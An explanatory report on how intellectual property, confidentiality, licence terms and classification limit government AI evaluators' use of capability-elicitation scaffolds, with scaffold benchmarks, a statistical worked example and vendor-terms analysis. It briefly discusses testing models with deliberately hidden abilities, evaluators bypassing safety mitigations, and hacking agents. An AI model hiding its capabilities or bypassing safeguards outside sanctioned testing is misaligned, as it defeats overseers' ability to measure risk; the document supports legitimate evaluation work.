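# Intellectual property and confidentiality limits on government access to AI capability elicitation tools

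## What elicitation tools are and how governments come to use them

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra computing time, surrounding software or further training. Governments that test models for dangerous abilities depend on it, because careless testing makes a model look weaker than it is. The elicitation tools are mostly software, and many of the best belong to developers (the companies that build the models) or to security firms, which may refuse to share them or may restrict how testers use them and what testers write about them. These restrictions, along with secrecy rules, limit how much a government can learn about a model independently and how much it can tell others.

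The best-known government bodies that test AI models, called public evaluators here, are British, American and European. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally named the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and it tests advanced models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the autumn of 2026 it began to appear under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the old one. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The EU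 AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Why the software around a model matters

A language model takes in text and produces text. If asked to break into a test computer, a model on its own can describe an attack, but it cannot run a command or see the result. Someone has to write software that picks each command out of the model's output, runs it and feeds the result back, so that the model can act in steps. This software is called an agent scaffold, or harness. Two teams can test the same model with different scaffolds and get different scores. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance one setup gets from a model and what a better setup would get.

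Scaffolds are one of several elicitation techniques. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task into pieces, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. The institute compares the gains from elicitation to those from training a model with five to twenty times the computing power.

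Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do if evaluators tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later use for the test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual precaution, which is to keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. It also acknowledges that the institute has a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. This shortfall matters most when a result is reassuring. A model that completes a task in a sound test can do the task, but a failure may be due to either the model or the scaffold, and evaluators can find out which only by trying a better scaffold.

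### One scaffold, part by part

A scaffold made by a government is the easiest to examine, because anyone can read its code. UK AISI's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for writing and running model tests, which the institute develops with Meridian Labs. One of its worked examples is a "capture the flag" challenge, a standard computer security exercise in which the player has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, on a sealed-off computer. The scaffold in the example is a general-purpose agent of a common type called ReAct, and UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents its parts.

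The instructions come first and describe the model's role as a capture-the-flag player, the sort of machine it is on and what a flag looks like. Inspect adds a standing prompt with instructions to reason before acting and to call a tool named "submit" once the model has an answer.

The example supplies two other tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python code. Both work inside a sandbox, an isolated container that keeps the model's commands off the tester's own machine. Harder tasks may need specialist tools. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* mentions software for analysing binaries, which are programs compiled into machine code.

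The action loop connects these. The model reasons, calls a tool, gets the result and repeats until it calls "submit". Models sometimes say they will use a tool but then don't call it. Some loops stop at that point, and the run ends without an answer. Inspect's loop instead sends a short message telling the model to continue or submit. Without this message, some runs would count against the model because of a formatting error.

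Long tasks can fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. By default, the run ends when the window is full. The evaluator can instead drop old messages, which shortens the conversation by about 30%, or have a model write a summary that replaces most of the history, which UK AISI calls summary compaction. The model then loses access to any details in the replaced messages that the summary omits.

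The model gets one submission by default, but the example allows three, so the model can keep working and try again after a wrong answer. The institute argues that this is realistic because an engineer fixing a bug also runs the tests, sees them fail and tries again. A separate setting repeats requests that a content filter has blocked, since a request near the filter's boundary will sometimes get through on a later try.

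A budget caps the whole run. The example stops at thirty messages, and evaluators can also limit time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model processes). A model that was one step from the flag when the budget ran out fails, just as a model that made no progress does.

Scoring is technically separate from the scaffold. Inspect divides a test into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them, and the scaffold is the solver. In practice, the scaffold and scorer are hard to separate, because a loop with retries has to run the scorer partway through. Scoring a flag is simple because the answer passes if it contains the right string. For free-form answers, Inspect can use a second model as the grader, and that model's instructions also need careful writing.

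Little about the general design of these tools is secret. UK AISI warns that it can be surprisingly difficult to hand-tune an agent that beats a plain ReAct agent across diverse tasks. This suggests that a proprietary scaffold's value lies mostly in its fit to a particular field or model, which comes from the exact wording of its prompts, its specialist tools and settings, and its makers' knowledge of what they tried and dropped.

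### Four ways to get a scaffold

A public evaluator can build its own elicitation tools, as UK AISI does on a large scale. Its research agenda, as of 2025, describes general-purpose agents built for its work on cyber misuse and autonomous systems, and reports that its agent then held the top score on Cybench, a public set of security challenges. UK AISI says it also built its own sandboxing tools because some existing ones could run Python code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system. An evaluator that builds its own tools isn't bound by anyone else's terms, at least for the parts it wrote itself, but it needs money and engineers. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

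Using an open-source scaffold is cheaper. UK AISI's *Framework for large language model evaluations* lists Inspect's licence as MIT, which lets other governments use and alter the code. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, and UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new version on 31 October. However, free scaffolds may well lag behind commercial ones, because a company that earns its income from a scaffold has little reason to give it away.

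The third route is to license an existing scaffold or commission a new one. Licensing can be technically easy, because Inspect can already run outside agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI as the solver in a test, but the government would still have to accept the owner's terms. Outside firms do not yet appear in this account as suppliers of commissioned scaffolds, but they already supply governments with related products. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, which Scale produced to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. DualChem is test material rather than a scaffold, but a similar partnership could produce a scaffold, and the contract would have to settle who may use it afterwards.

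The evaluator can instead send its tasks to the tool's owner, which runs them on its own scaffold and returns the scores. The owner reveals nothing about the tool, but the evaluator has to trust the owner's account of the run and show its tasks to a company that may be the developer of the model under test. UK AISI worries about this exposure even when it runs tests itself on a developer's systems, and it wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests.

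A middle option between the last two routes is for the evaluator to learn much of the know-how from the developer's staff without getting the software. In its early lessons, UK AISI asks developers for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the staff who know the model best. It wants those discussions to cover elicitation techniques and the results of the developer's own tests.

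### Which rights cover which parts

Four kinds of legal right bear on a scaffold, and they protect different things.

- **Copyright** is the right to control the copying and adaptation of an original work. It covers the scaffold's code and probably its longer prompts, but not the idea of a loop with retries, which anyone may write afresh.
- **A trade secret** is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished prompts, tuned settings and records of failed experiments all fit the description. The protection ends once the information is public, and it does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently.
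- **A patent** is a right, for a limited term, to stop others from using an invention, which the owner must describe in public in return. It could cover a new technical method, say for managing an agent's memory, even against someone who came up with the method alone. How readily a patent office will grant one for software varies from country to country.
- **A contract** binds only those who agree to it, but it can reach any part of the scaffold and also what people do with it: which models they test, on whose computers, and what they say about the results.

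A licence is the owner's permission to do what one of these rights would otherwise forbid, and it usually comes with contract terms. For an evaluator, the contract is often the most restrictive of the four. A team that has never seen a company's scaffold can build something similar from published papers with little risk under copyright or trade secret law. But if the team has studied the scaffold under a confidentiality agreement, it may later have to show that it built its own tool without using what it saw. The technical discussions that UK AISI asks for carry some of this risk.

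### Three reasons for secrecy

Ownership is only one reason a scaffold, or a result obtained with it, may stay secret. UK AISI distinguishes two kinds of sensitive material in its own work. One is commercial material, such as details of an unreleased model that would be valuable to a competitor. The institute gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, and it shares the material only with staff who need to know it. Commercial secrecy exists for the owner's benefit, so the owner can waive or sell it, and its value tends to fade as products age.

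The other kind is dangerous in itself. A scaffold that draws out a model's ability to attack computer networks can also be used to attack them, whoever owns it. UK AISI says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, and its research agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science. Restricting such material to people with a good reason to have it reduces the danger, whereas getting the owner's consent does not.

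Test questions also belong under this heading, though leaking them does less harm. If they end up in a model's training data, the model may score well on them without being more capable. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, mentions keeping questions or answers private as a way to reduce this risk. NIST does so in a testing programme announced in July 2026, in which developers have no access to the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

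Government classification is the third reason. The state restricts information, normally on grounds of national security, and only the state can lift the restriction. Governments can also withhold information without classifying it, and these decisions need not involve any company's property rights. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released later that month, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House declined to give a nonprofit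 key documents on its voluntary testing framework, for which the nonprofit had sued.

All three reasons can apply to a single tool. For example, a security firm might sell a government a scaffold for finding flaws in software. The firm wants to keep the scaffold from competitors, the scaffold would be useful to criminals, and an intelligence agency may have classified the flaws found with it. Buying out the firm's rights would remove only the first reason.

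These limits can prevent a public evaluator from doing four things. It may be unable to run a scaffold because the owner refuses access or forbids the use. It may run the scaffold once but be unable to reproduce the result by repeating the test with the same model, scaffold and settings, because the licence has expired or the owner has changed the software. This can be a regulatory problem as well as a scientific one, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. The evaluator may also be unable to publish what it found, or enough about the method for readers to judge the finding. Finally, it may be unable to share the scaffold or the full results with another government, which then cannot check the score it has been given.

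## How much a test result depends on the scaffold

A public evaluator that cannot use a company's scaffold loses little if a free one gets the same performance from the model. Testing this requires changing only the scaffold and keeping the model and tasks the same. Many published comparisons change both the model and the scaffold. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gives Anthropic's coding tool a score of 58 with Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's a score of 53 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The five-point difference could come from the model, the tool or both. In comparisons that keep the model the same, the scaffold's effect varies widely. Changing the scaffold raised a model's score by 80 percentage points on one benchmark but made no measurable difference on another set of tasks.

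### Where the scaffold made a large difference

The scaffold has the biggest effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. The agent has to work out both by playing, and its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was wider, at 97.5% against 49.8%.

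The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between requests. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted one, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran an earlier model on both at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at the highest level, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. At the "low" level, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. With the adapter, the score barely depended on reasoning effort. A tester who had only the standard setup would have underestimated the model's ability and overestimated the importance of reasoning effort. The standard setup was also more expensive at the highest level, at about $26,000 compared with $17,000 for the adapter.

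The scaffold can also change which model ranks first. On the standard setup, Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are probably adapter scores, since the figure listed for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapter score. A government checking whether a foreign model has caught up with a domestic one could therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable setups.

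The right setup depends on what the test is for. OpenAI objected to the standard setup in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retained reasoning and compaction, the two features the adapter now uses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That makes sense for ranking models. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the higher score, because anyone who pays for the model can turn on the same settings. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

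None of this shows that governments need companies' secret code. ARC Prize documents both setups in an open-source repository, but cannot read the reasoning that the adapter carries over. To get the high score, a tester needed OpenAI's service and had to know which settings to use.

An open scaffold has also matched a closed one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with an open-source toolkit, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The scaffold writes every move to a log file. The model searches the log, writes small programs to test its ideas and saves a plan of action, which the scaffold carries out. Strands Agents adds that a scaffold from NVIDIA reached 100% with the same model, but that NVIDIA did not publish the code. Both results come from vendors. The Strands run also seems to have used the 25 public games, whereas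 the leaderboard uses games that ARC Prize does not publish, so the two Opus 5 scores are not directly comparable. Because both scaffolds finished near the maximum score, the test could not have shown much difference between them.

ARC-AGI-3 tasks are very different from computer hacking or biology. A smaller example comes from CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, a results page from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists the same model at 26.67% with a scaffold designed for the benchmark and 11.11% with a general-purpose one. Each run cost roughly $30. The specialised scaffold more than doubled the score, but the percentages correspond to 12 and 5 solved tasks out of 45, so the true ratio is very uncertain.

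### A security firm's claim

Public evaluators have the most reason to worry about private scaffolds when they test hacking. XBOW is a security firm whose AI agent attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model scored about the same as its predecessor, o3, on hacking challenges in OpenAI's own tests. Later that month, however, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the company's agent passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with the mix of Anthropic and Google models it had used before. With GPT-5, the agent also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

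De Moor and Ziegler credit much of this to the platform. XBOW gives the model tools with inputs and outputs suited to language models, because ordinary hacking software is hard for them to operate. Several agents specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinating program selects which leads they pursue.

This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the experiment does not test it because XBOW changed the model and kept the scaffold. Measuring what the scaffold adds would require running GPT-5 with a plain scaffold on the same targets, and de Moor and Ziegler report no such run. OpenAI's tests do not provide this comparison because they used different tasks. When XBOW assessed a newer model in April 2026, it still had a policy of not testing models in isolation (XBOW, 2026).

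GPT-5 and o3 performed similarly in OpenAI's tests, but XBOW reportedly got little benefit from o3 and a great deal from GPT-5. If that holds up, a new model can be much more dangerous than the last one in ways that only a strong scaffold reveals. A public evaluator with a weak scaffold would then miss both how dangerous the new model is and how much the danger has increased.

### Where the scaffold made no clear difference

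METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has run the kind of test that XBOW did not. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's two usual general-purpose scaffolds are ReAct, the simple loop that UK AISI also uses, and Triframe, which is more elaborate. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the top-rated action.

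METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no evidence that Claude Code and Codex do better than the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. Sceptics had wondered whether they would, given how much engineering Anthropic and OpenAI have put into them. METR tested Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It compared the results by bootstrapping, which means recalculating them many times on randomly redrawn samples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may be slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

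METR also checked whether it had accidentally handicapped the commercial tools. It read transcripts of tasks on which they had done much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. The token budget might also have been too small, because Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its 8 million tokens per run. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

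The transcripts suggest why the commercial tools had no advantage. People mostly use them interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

This is better evidence than XBOW's, but it covers only two models from 2025 and mostly software tasks. METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, would do better in Codex, and doubts only that it would do more than twice as well. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise, and METR's range for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes. A reply, apparently from METR staff, to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* attributes most of that width to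 uncertainty about the tasks. If so, comparisons between models on the same tasks are more reliable than the ranges suggest, and comparisons between scaffolds should be too. Even so, METR's test could easily have missed a moderate gain.

The results may differ because the scaffolds were compared against different baselines. ARC Prize's standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. METR's scaffolds did not, so a commercial tool had less to add. A proprietary scaffold probably makes little difference to an evaluator that already has a good general one, at least for software work. It could matter much more in a field that needs specialist tools, as the CORE-Bench scores suggest and XBOW claims. Trying several free scaffolds also helps, because the best one may depend on the model. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

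### The British protocol for elicitation experiments

An evaluator without the best scaffold can still use the ones it has systematically. Elicitation methods are often inconsistent, and what works for one model or task may not work for the next. To address this, UK AISI's Science of Evaluations team developed a checklist over two months. Its main items are below, in the order a team would probably reach them.

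1. **Choose a baseline.** The team picks a starting setup, such as a plain ReAct agent. Without one, it cannot say how much a new technique adds.
2. **Choose the analysis.** The team decides what kind of comparison it is making. If it leaves this until the results are in, it may be tempted to pick the method that favours its preferred scaffold.
3. **Run a pilot.** A small trial reveals broken tools and unclear instructions before the team pays for the full experiment.
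4. **Keep tuning and testing apart.** Besides using separate tasks for the two, the team has to consider whether the tasks it tunes on resemble those in the test, since a scaffold that fits one set may do badly on the other.
5. **Improve the setup.** The team looks for egregious failures and fixes them, checks that the model is using its tools properly and works through the prompting techniques that might help. One of these is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
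6. **Record everything in a common format.** This includes techniques that failed, so that colleagues do not waste time on them.

UK AISI treats some of the fifth step as craft and expects its advice there to change with experience. Access to a company's engineers would help most at this step. Companies also keep records like those in the sixth step, but a government that licenses a scaffold may get the finished code without them. It would then have to rediscover the failures in those records to adapt the scaffold to a new model.

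The institute also uses elicitation experiments to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Which missing scaffolds matter depends partly on the attacker. If a security firm sells its scaffold widely, criminals may be able to get it, and a test without it could understate what they can do. If a developer keeps a scaffold to itself, outsiders would have to steal it or build something similar, but the scaffold still matters for risks inside the company, such as a model that automates the company's own research.

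An attacker's tools also improve after the test. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that evaluates elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have often drawn new capabilities out of existing models, sometimes long after release. Testing with today's best scaffold gives an evaluator some warning of such gains. UK AISI also sees the results as a cheap indication of what future models will do with less help.

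### What a second team needs

To reproduce an agent test, a second team needs the tasks and the items below, not just the model's name and the final score.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The developer may have updated the model under the same name. A different level of reasoning effort can also change the score, and the team cannot tell this from a failed reproduction. |
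| Scaffold version | Updates change how the loop handles memory, retries and errors. Two teams can use "the same" scaffold and run different software. |
| Prompts | The team has to guess the instructions. If its score is lower, the original result may be wrong or the guess may be poor. |
| Tools and sandbox | A missing program or blocked internet connection can make a task impossible. |
| Budget | A smaller budget can turn the first team's successes into failures. |
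| Scorer | The team may mark the same answer differently. |
| Transcripts | Nobody outside the first team can check whether a success was genuine or a failure was due to a technical fault. |

Some of these details are small. In METR's comparison, the researcher added automatic retries for requests that timed out, and messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. One of the 69 task families in part of the test suite ran on a version without those messages, which METR disclosed in a footnote. METR found the error over spaces and line breaks only because it could read the transcripts. It also ran an automated check for cheating and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand. A second team with only the scores could not have found the error or checked for cheating in these ways.

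The tool owner decides whether to release the scaffold's code, prompts and specialist tools. The model developer decides how long an old model stays available and whether anyone can see its full reasoning. The evaluator normally controls the budget and the scorer, and could publish both without revealing anything about the scaffold.

Test transcripts are hard to publish, even if the evaluator holds them. They can contain every instruction the scaffold sent to the model, so publishing them could reveal the owner's prompts. In a hacking test, they may also contain a working attack. The owner's consent would resolve the confidentiality problem but not the risk of misuse. Removing the dangerous steps reduces that risk, but it can also remove what a second team needs to judge whether the attack worked.

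Readers of government assessments, including CAISI's reports on Chinese models, need the same information. If the government's score for a model is lower than the developer's, readers cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the developer inflated its claim or the government tested with a weaker scaffold.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a public evaluator decides that it would be cause for concern if a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The model it tests solves 30 with a public scaffold and 45 with a security firm's proprietary scaffold.

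Each score is an estimate, because another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, an approximate 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The test result is 30% ± 9 points (21% to 39%) with the public scaffold and 45% ± 10 points (35% to 55%) with the proprietary one.

The range accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for a poor scaffold. Because the whole range lies under 40%, an evaluator that had only the public scaffold might announce that the model was below the threshold without knowing what a better scaffold could do. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the range would shrink to between 25.5% and 34.5%. The evaluator would then be more confident but would know no more about the effect of a better scaffold.

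The proprietary result does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold either. A model with a true success rate of 40% would solve 45 or more of 100 tasks about 18% of the time. An evaluator with both results should say it cannot rule out a success rate of 40% or more. Extra tasks would help here. If the model solved 45% of 400 tasks, the range would run from just over 40% to just under 50%.

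The evaluator may also want to know how much the proprietary scaffold adds. The difference is 15 points, with a rough range of 2 to 28 points based on the two totals alone. Results for each task can narrow this range. Suppose the proprietary scaffold solved 27 of the 30 tasks that the public one solved, plus 18 others. The standard error for paired results is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the total number of tasks, *b* is the number that only the proprietary scaffold solved, and *c* is the number that only the public one solved. With *b* = 18 and *c* = 3, the range is about 6.5 to 23.5 points. An owner that permits the release of totals but not task-by-task results therefore leaves readers with a less precise estimate of the gain.

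Suppose the evaluator faces one of three restrictions. It may be unable to use the proprietary scaffold, it may be free to use the scaffold but not to name it, or it may have been able to run the scaffold once and name it but have no right to run it again.

| Conclusion | Cannot use it | Cannot name it | Cannot rerun it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves about 30% with the public scaffold | Survives | Survives | Survives |
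| The model stays below 40% with any scaffold | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| At least one scaffold gets about 45% | Unknown | Survives, on the evaluator's word | Survives as a single measurement |
| The proprietary scaffold adds about 15 points | Unknown | Survives, but readers cannot tell which product it describes | Survives for the versions tested |
| The next model is more capable than this one | Testable on the public scaffold only | Testable on both, but outsiders can check only one | Testable on the public scaffold only |

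If the evaluator cannot use the scaffold, it should report 30% as the result of one setup and say how large an elicitation gap would change the verdict. In this case, a scaffold that solved a third more tasks would reach the threshold. The specialised CORE-Bench scaffold improved on the general one by far more than that, while METR found no clear improvement, so the evaluator could not conclude that the model was below the threshold. If the public scaffold had solved 55 tasks, the range would be 45% to 65%, and no better scaffold could overturn the finding that the model was above the threshold.

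An evaluator who cannot name the scaffold can still publish the warning, but readers will have trouble judging it. They cannot tell whether criminals could buy the scaffold or whether its owner competes with the model's developer. They also cannot investigate whether the owner tuned the scaffold on similar tasks, which would make the 45% figure too high.

A ban on rerunning the restricted scaffold limits how well the evaluator can later correct errors and compare models. Suppose the scorer wrongly passed six of the 45 answers. The evaluator can correct the score to 39 from its saved transcripts. But if a network problem cut some runs short, the evaluator cannot learn what the model would have done. If a new model solves 38 tasks with the public scaffold a year later, the evaluator can compare this with the earlier 30, but it cannot tell whether the new model would beat 45 with the restricted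 scaffold.

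## Who owns a scaffold and what its licence allows

A scaffold's ownership and licence terms determine whether an evaluator may rerun it, change it or give it to someone else. Different parties usually own different parts of a test. For example, if a public evaluator runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on hacking tasks written by the evaluator's staff, Anthropic owns the scaffold, the evaluator controls the tasks, and the transcripts contain material from both.

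### Following the rights through one test

The table gives the usual position, which a contract can change.

| Part of the test | Usual owner | Main limit on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The tool owner | The licence |
| The evaluator's changes to it | The evaluator, for what it added | The changes may be useless without the scaffold, which it cannot pass on without permission |
| Prompts | The tool owner for built-in ones, the evaluator for its own | The built-in ones may be trade secrets |
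| Test tasks | Whoever wrote them, or whoever commissioned them if the contract transfers ownership | The contract with the author |
| Transcripts | The evaluator for its own text and the model's output | They may include the tool owner's prompts |
| Scores | Nobody, because copyright does not cover facts | Any promise about publication |

Transcripts are the hardest part to sort out because they contain the scaffold's built-in instructions as well as the customer's inputs and outputs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps its inputs, owns the outputs and can treat both as its own confidential information. The agreement that OpenAI offers US agencies assigns ownership the same way. But Anthropic defines inputs as what the customer or its users submit, which leaves the status of the built-in instructions unclear, and its terms grant no rights by implication. A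 careful evaluator would treat those instructions as Anthropic's and remove them before publishing a transcript, even though the evaluator owns most of the rest.

An evaluator that repairs a fault in a closed scaffold may own the repair but have no right to give anyone a working copy of the repaired scaffold. In the US, federal evaluators would not own even the repair, because copyright there does not cover code that federal employees write as part of their jobs. Anyone in the United States could copy a repair by CAISI's staff, but they would still need a licence for the scaffold it repairs.

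### Open-source and closed agents

The three commercial agents that UK AISI's Inspect can run have quite different licences. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI's code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the code if they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. A government could repair Codex's action loop, send the new version to a partner country and publish it with the test results. It could also keep its changes private, because Apache 2.0 does not require their release.

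OpenAI is much stricter about the closed software it lets customers download. Under its *Service terms* (2026), customers "may not modify, redistribute, or sublicense" the software, may use it only with OpenAI's services, and must delete every copy when the agreement ends. They keep any wider rights granted by the licences of its open-source components. An evaluator can store the exact version of the open-source Codex CLI that it tested and run it again years later, but it would have to delete a closed tool covered by these terms when its agreement ended. Neither licence requires OpenAI to keep the old model running, so the evaluator may be unable to repeat the test even with Codex CLI.

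Gemini CLI is also under Apache 2.0, but the service behind it has separate terms, which depend on how the user signs in (Google, *Gemini CLI*). Google treats accessing that service directly with third-party software as a violation, such as using a Gemini CLI login with OpenClaw, an independent open-source agent. It is unclear whether a government's modified copy of Gemini CLI would count as third-party software. Evaluators would do better to use a paid API key, the credential that lets a program call the model, because different terms then apply.

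An owner can also move its work to a closed tool. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI would stop working for free users and individual subscribers on 18 June. Organisations with enterprise licences or paid API keys kept access, and Google promised them continued updates and its latest models. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, uses the same harness as Google's desktop product. Terminal Trove's *Antigravity CLI* lists the replacement as proprietary. Nobody can withdraw the Apache licence from code already released, so evaluators can keep using Gemini CLI. But if Google puts its best engineering into the closed tool, the open one will become a poorer guide to what Google's models can do.

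Claude Code has always been proprietary. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves all rights and states that the program "must not be modified" by customers who run it inside their own products or services, including hosted sandboxes. Each end user of such a product or service must also sign in with their own credentials. A government that runs Claude Code on its own machines for its own tests is probably not offering a product or service, but one that hosts a testing platform for other agencies might be. In either case, the general terms contain no permission to alter the software, so an evaluator would have to work around a fault in the loop or ask Anthropic to fix it. The evaluator can still choose the task instructions, the sandbox and the budget.

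### Which clauses bind a government tester

Governments often buy AI services on adapted versions of the ordinary terms. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's central purchasing, approved an adapted agreement from OpenAI in April 2026. It drops several terms that were in OpenAI's ordinary business agreement of May 2025, including compulsory arbitration, the customer's promise to cover OpenAI's legal losses, and OpenAI's general power to suspend a customer for breaking the agreement. Both agreements forbid the same uses, so an agency that buys the standard service accepts the same restrictions on use as a business does.

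For capability elicitation, the most awkward of these promises is that the customer will not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". An evaluator has to try to bypass them to find out what a determined criminal could get from a model. OpenAI may also suspend access, without notice if necessary, when a customer's use could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. An automated monitor may flag a realistic test of hacking or weapons knowledge as such a use.

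The ban on reverse engineering matters less for ordinary tests, because an evaluator can give an agent tasks and record what it does without trying to discover how the vendor built it. But OpenAI's definition includes any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services, which could cover getting a tool to reveal its hidden prompts. Anthropic forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services.

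EU law lets a lawful user of a program observe, study and test how it works to identify the ideas behind it, and a contract cannot remove that right. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors. The user in that case was the Belgian government's recruitment office. OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's consumer terms both make an exception where their restrictions conflict with applicable law. These rights help with a scaffold installed on the evaluator's own computers, but they are unlikely to help with one that runs on the company's servers, because the evaluator has no copy to study.

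Anthropic's ban on competing products is wider than OpenAI's. OpenAI forbids using its outputs to develop competing AI models. This could prevent an evaluator from training an open model on those outputs to see how much it improves, although customising a model through OpenAI's own service is allowed. Anthropic forbids access "to build a competing product or service". A government's free scaffold could count as a competitor to Claude Code because people can use one instead of the other, even though the government would not usually see it that way. An evaluator who wants to study Claude Code while improving a public scaffold should first settle with Anthropic, in writing, whether the ban applies.

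The agency agreement forbids employees from sharing logins and customers from transferring API keys. A second agency that wants to check a result therefore needs its own account and contract, even if the first agency is willing to lend its setup.

Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's agency agreement expressly bans publishing benchmark scores, though some older software licences did. OpenAI's agreement requires written permission for public statements about the customer's relationship with the company, and it incorporates a separate policy on sharing and publication. Publishing a score is different from announcing a partnership, but an evaluator may want to do both in the same report.

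A negotiated agreement can replace any of these clauses, provided the exception is in the right document. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a signed order form overrides the standard agreement, but terms printed on an agency's own purchase order have no effect. The US agency version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires agencies that want extra rights to "negotiate a written addendum". A testing agreement needs to replace the ban on bypassing safeguards, because that ban makes serious elicitation impossible. Developers have less reason to give up their bans on reverse engineering and competing products, and most tests can proceed with those bans in place.

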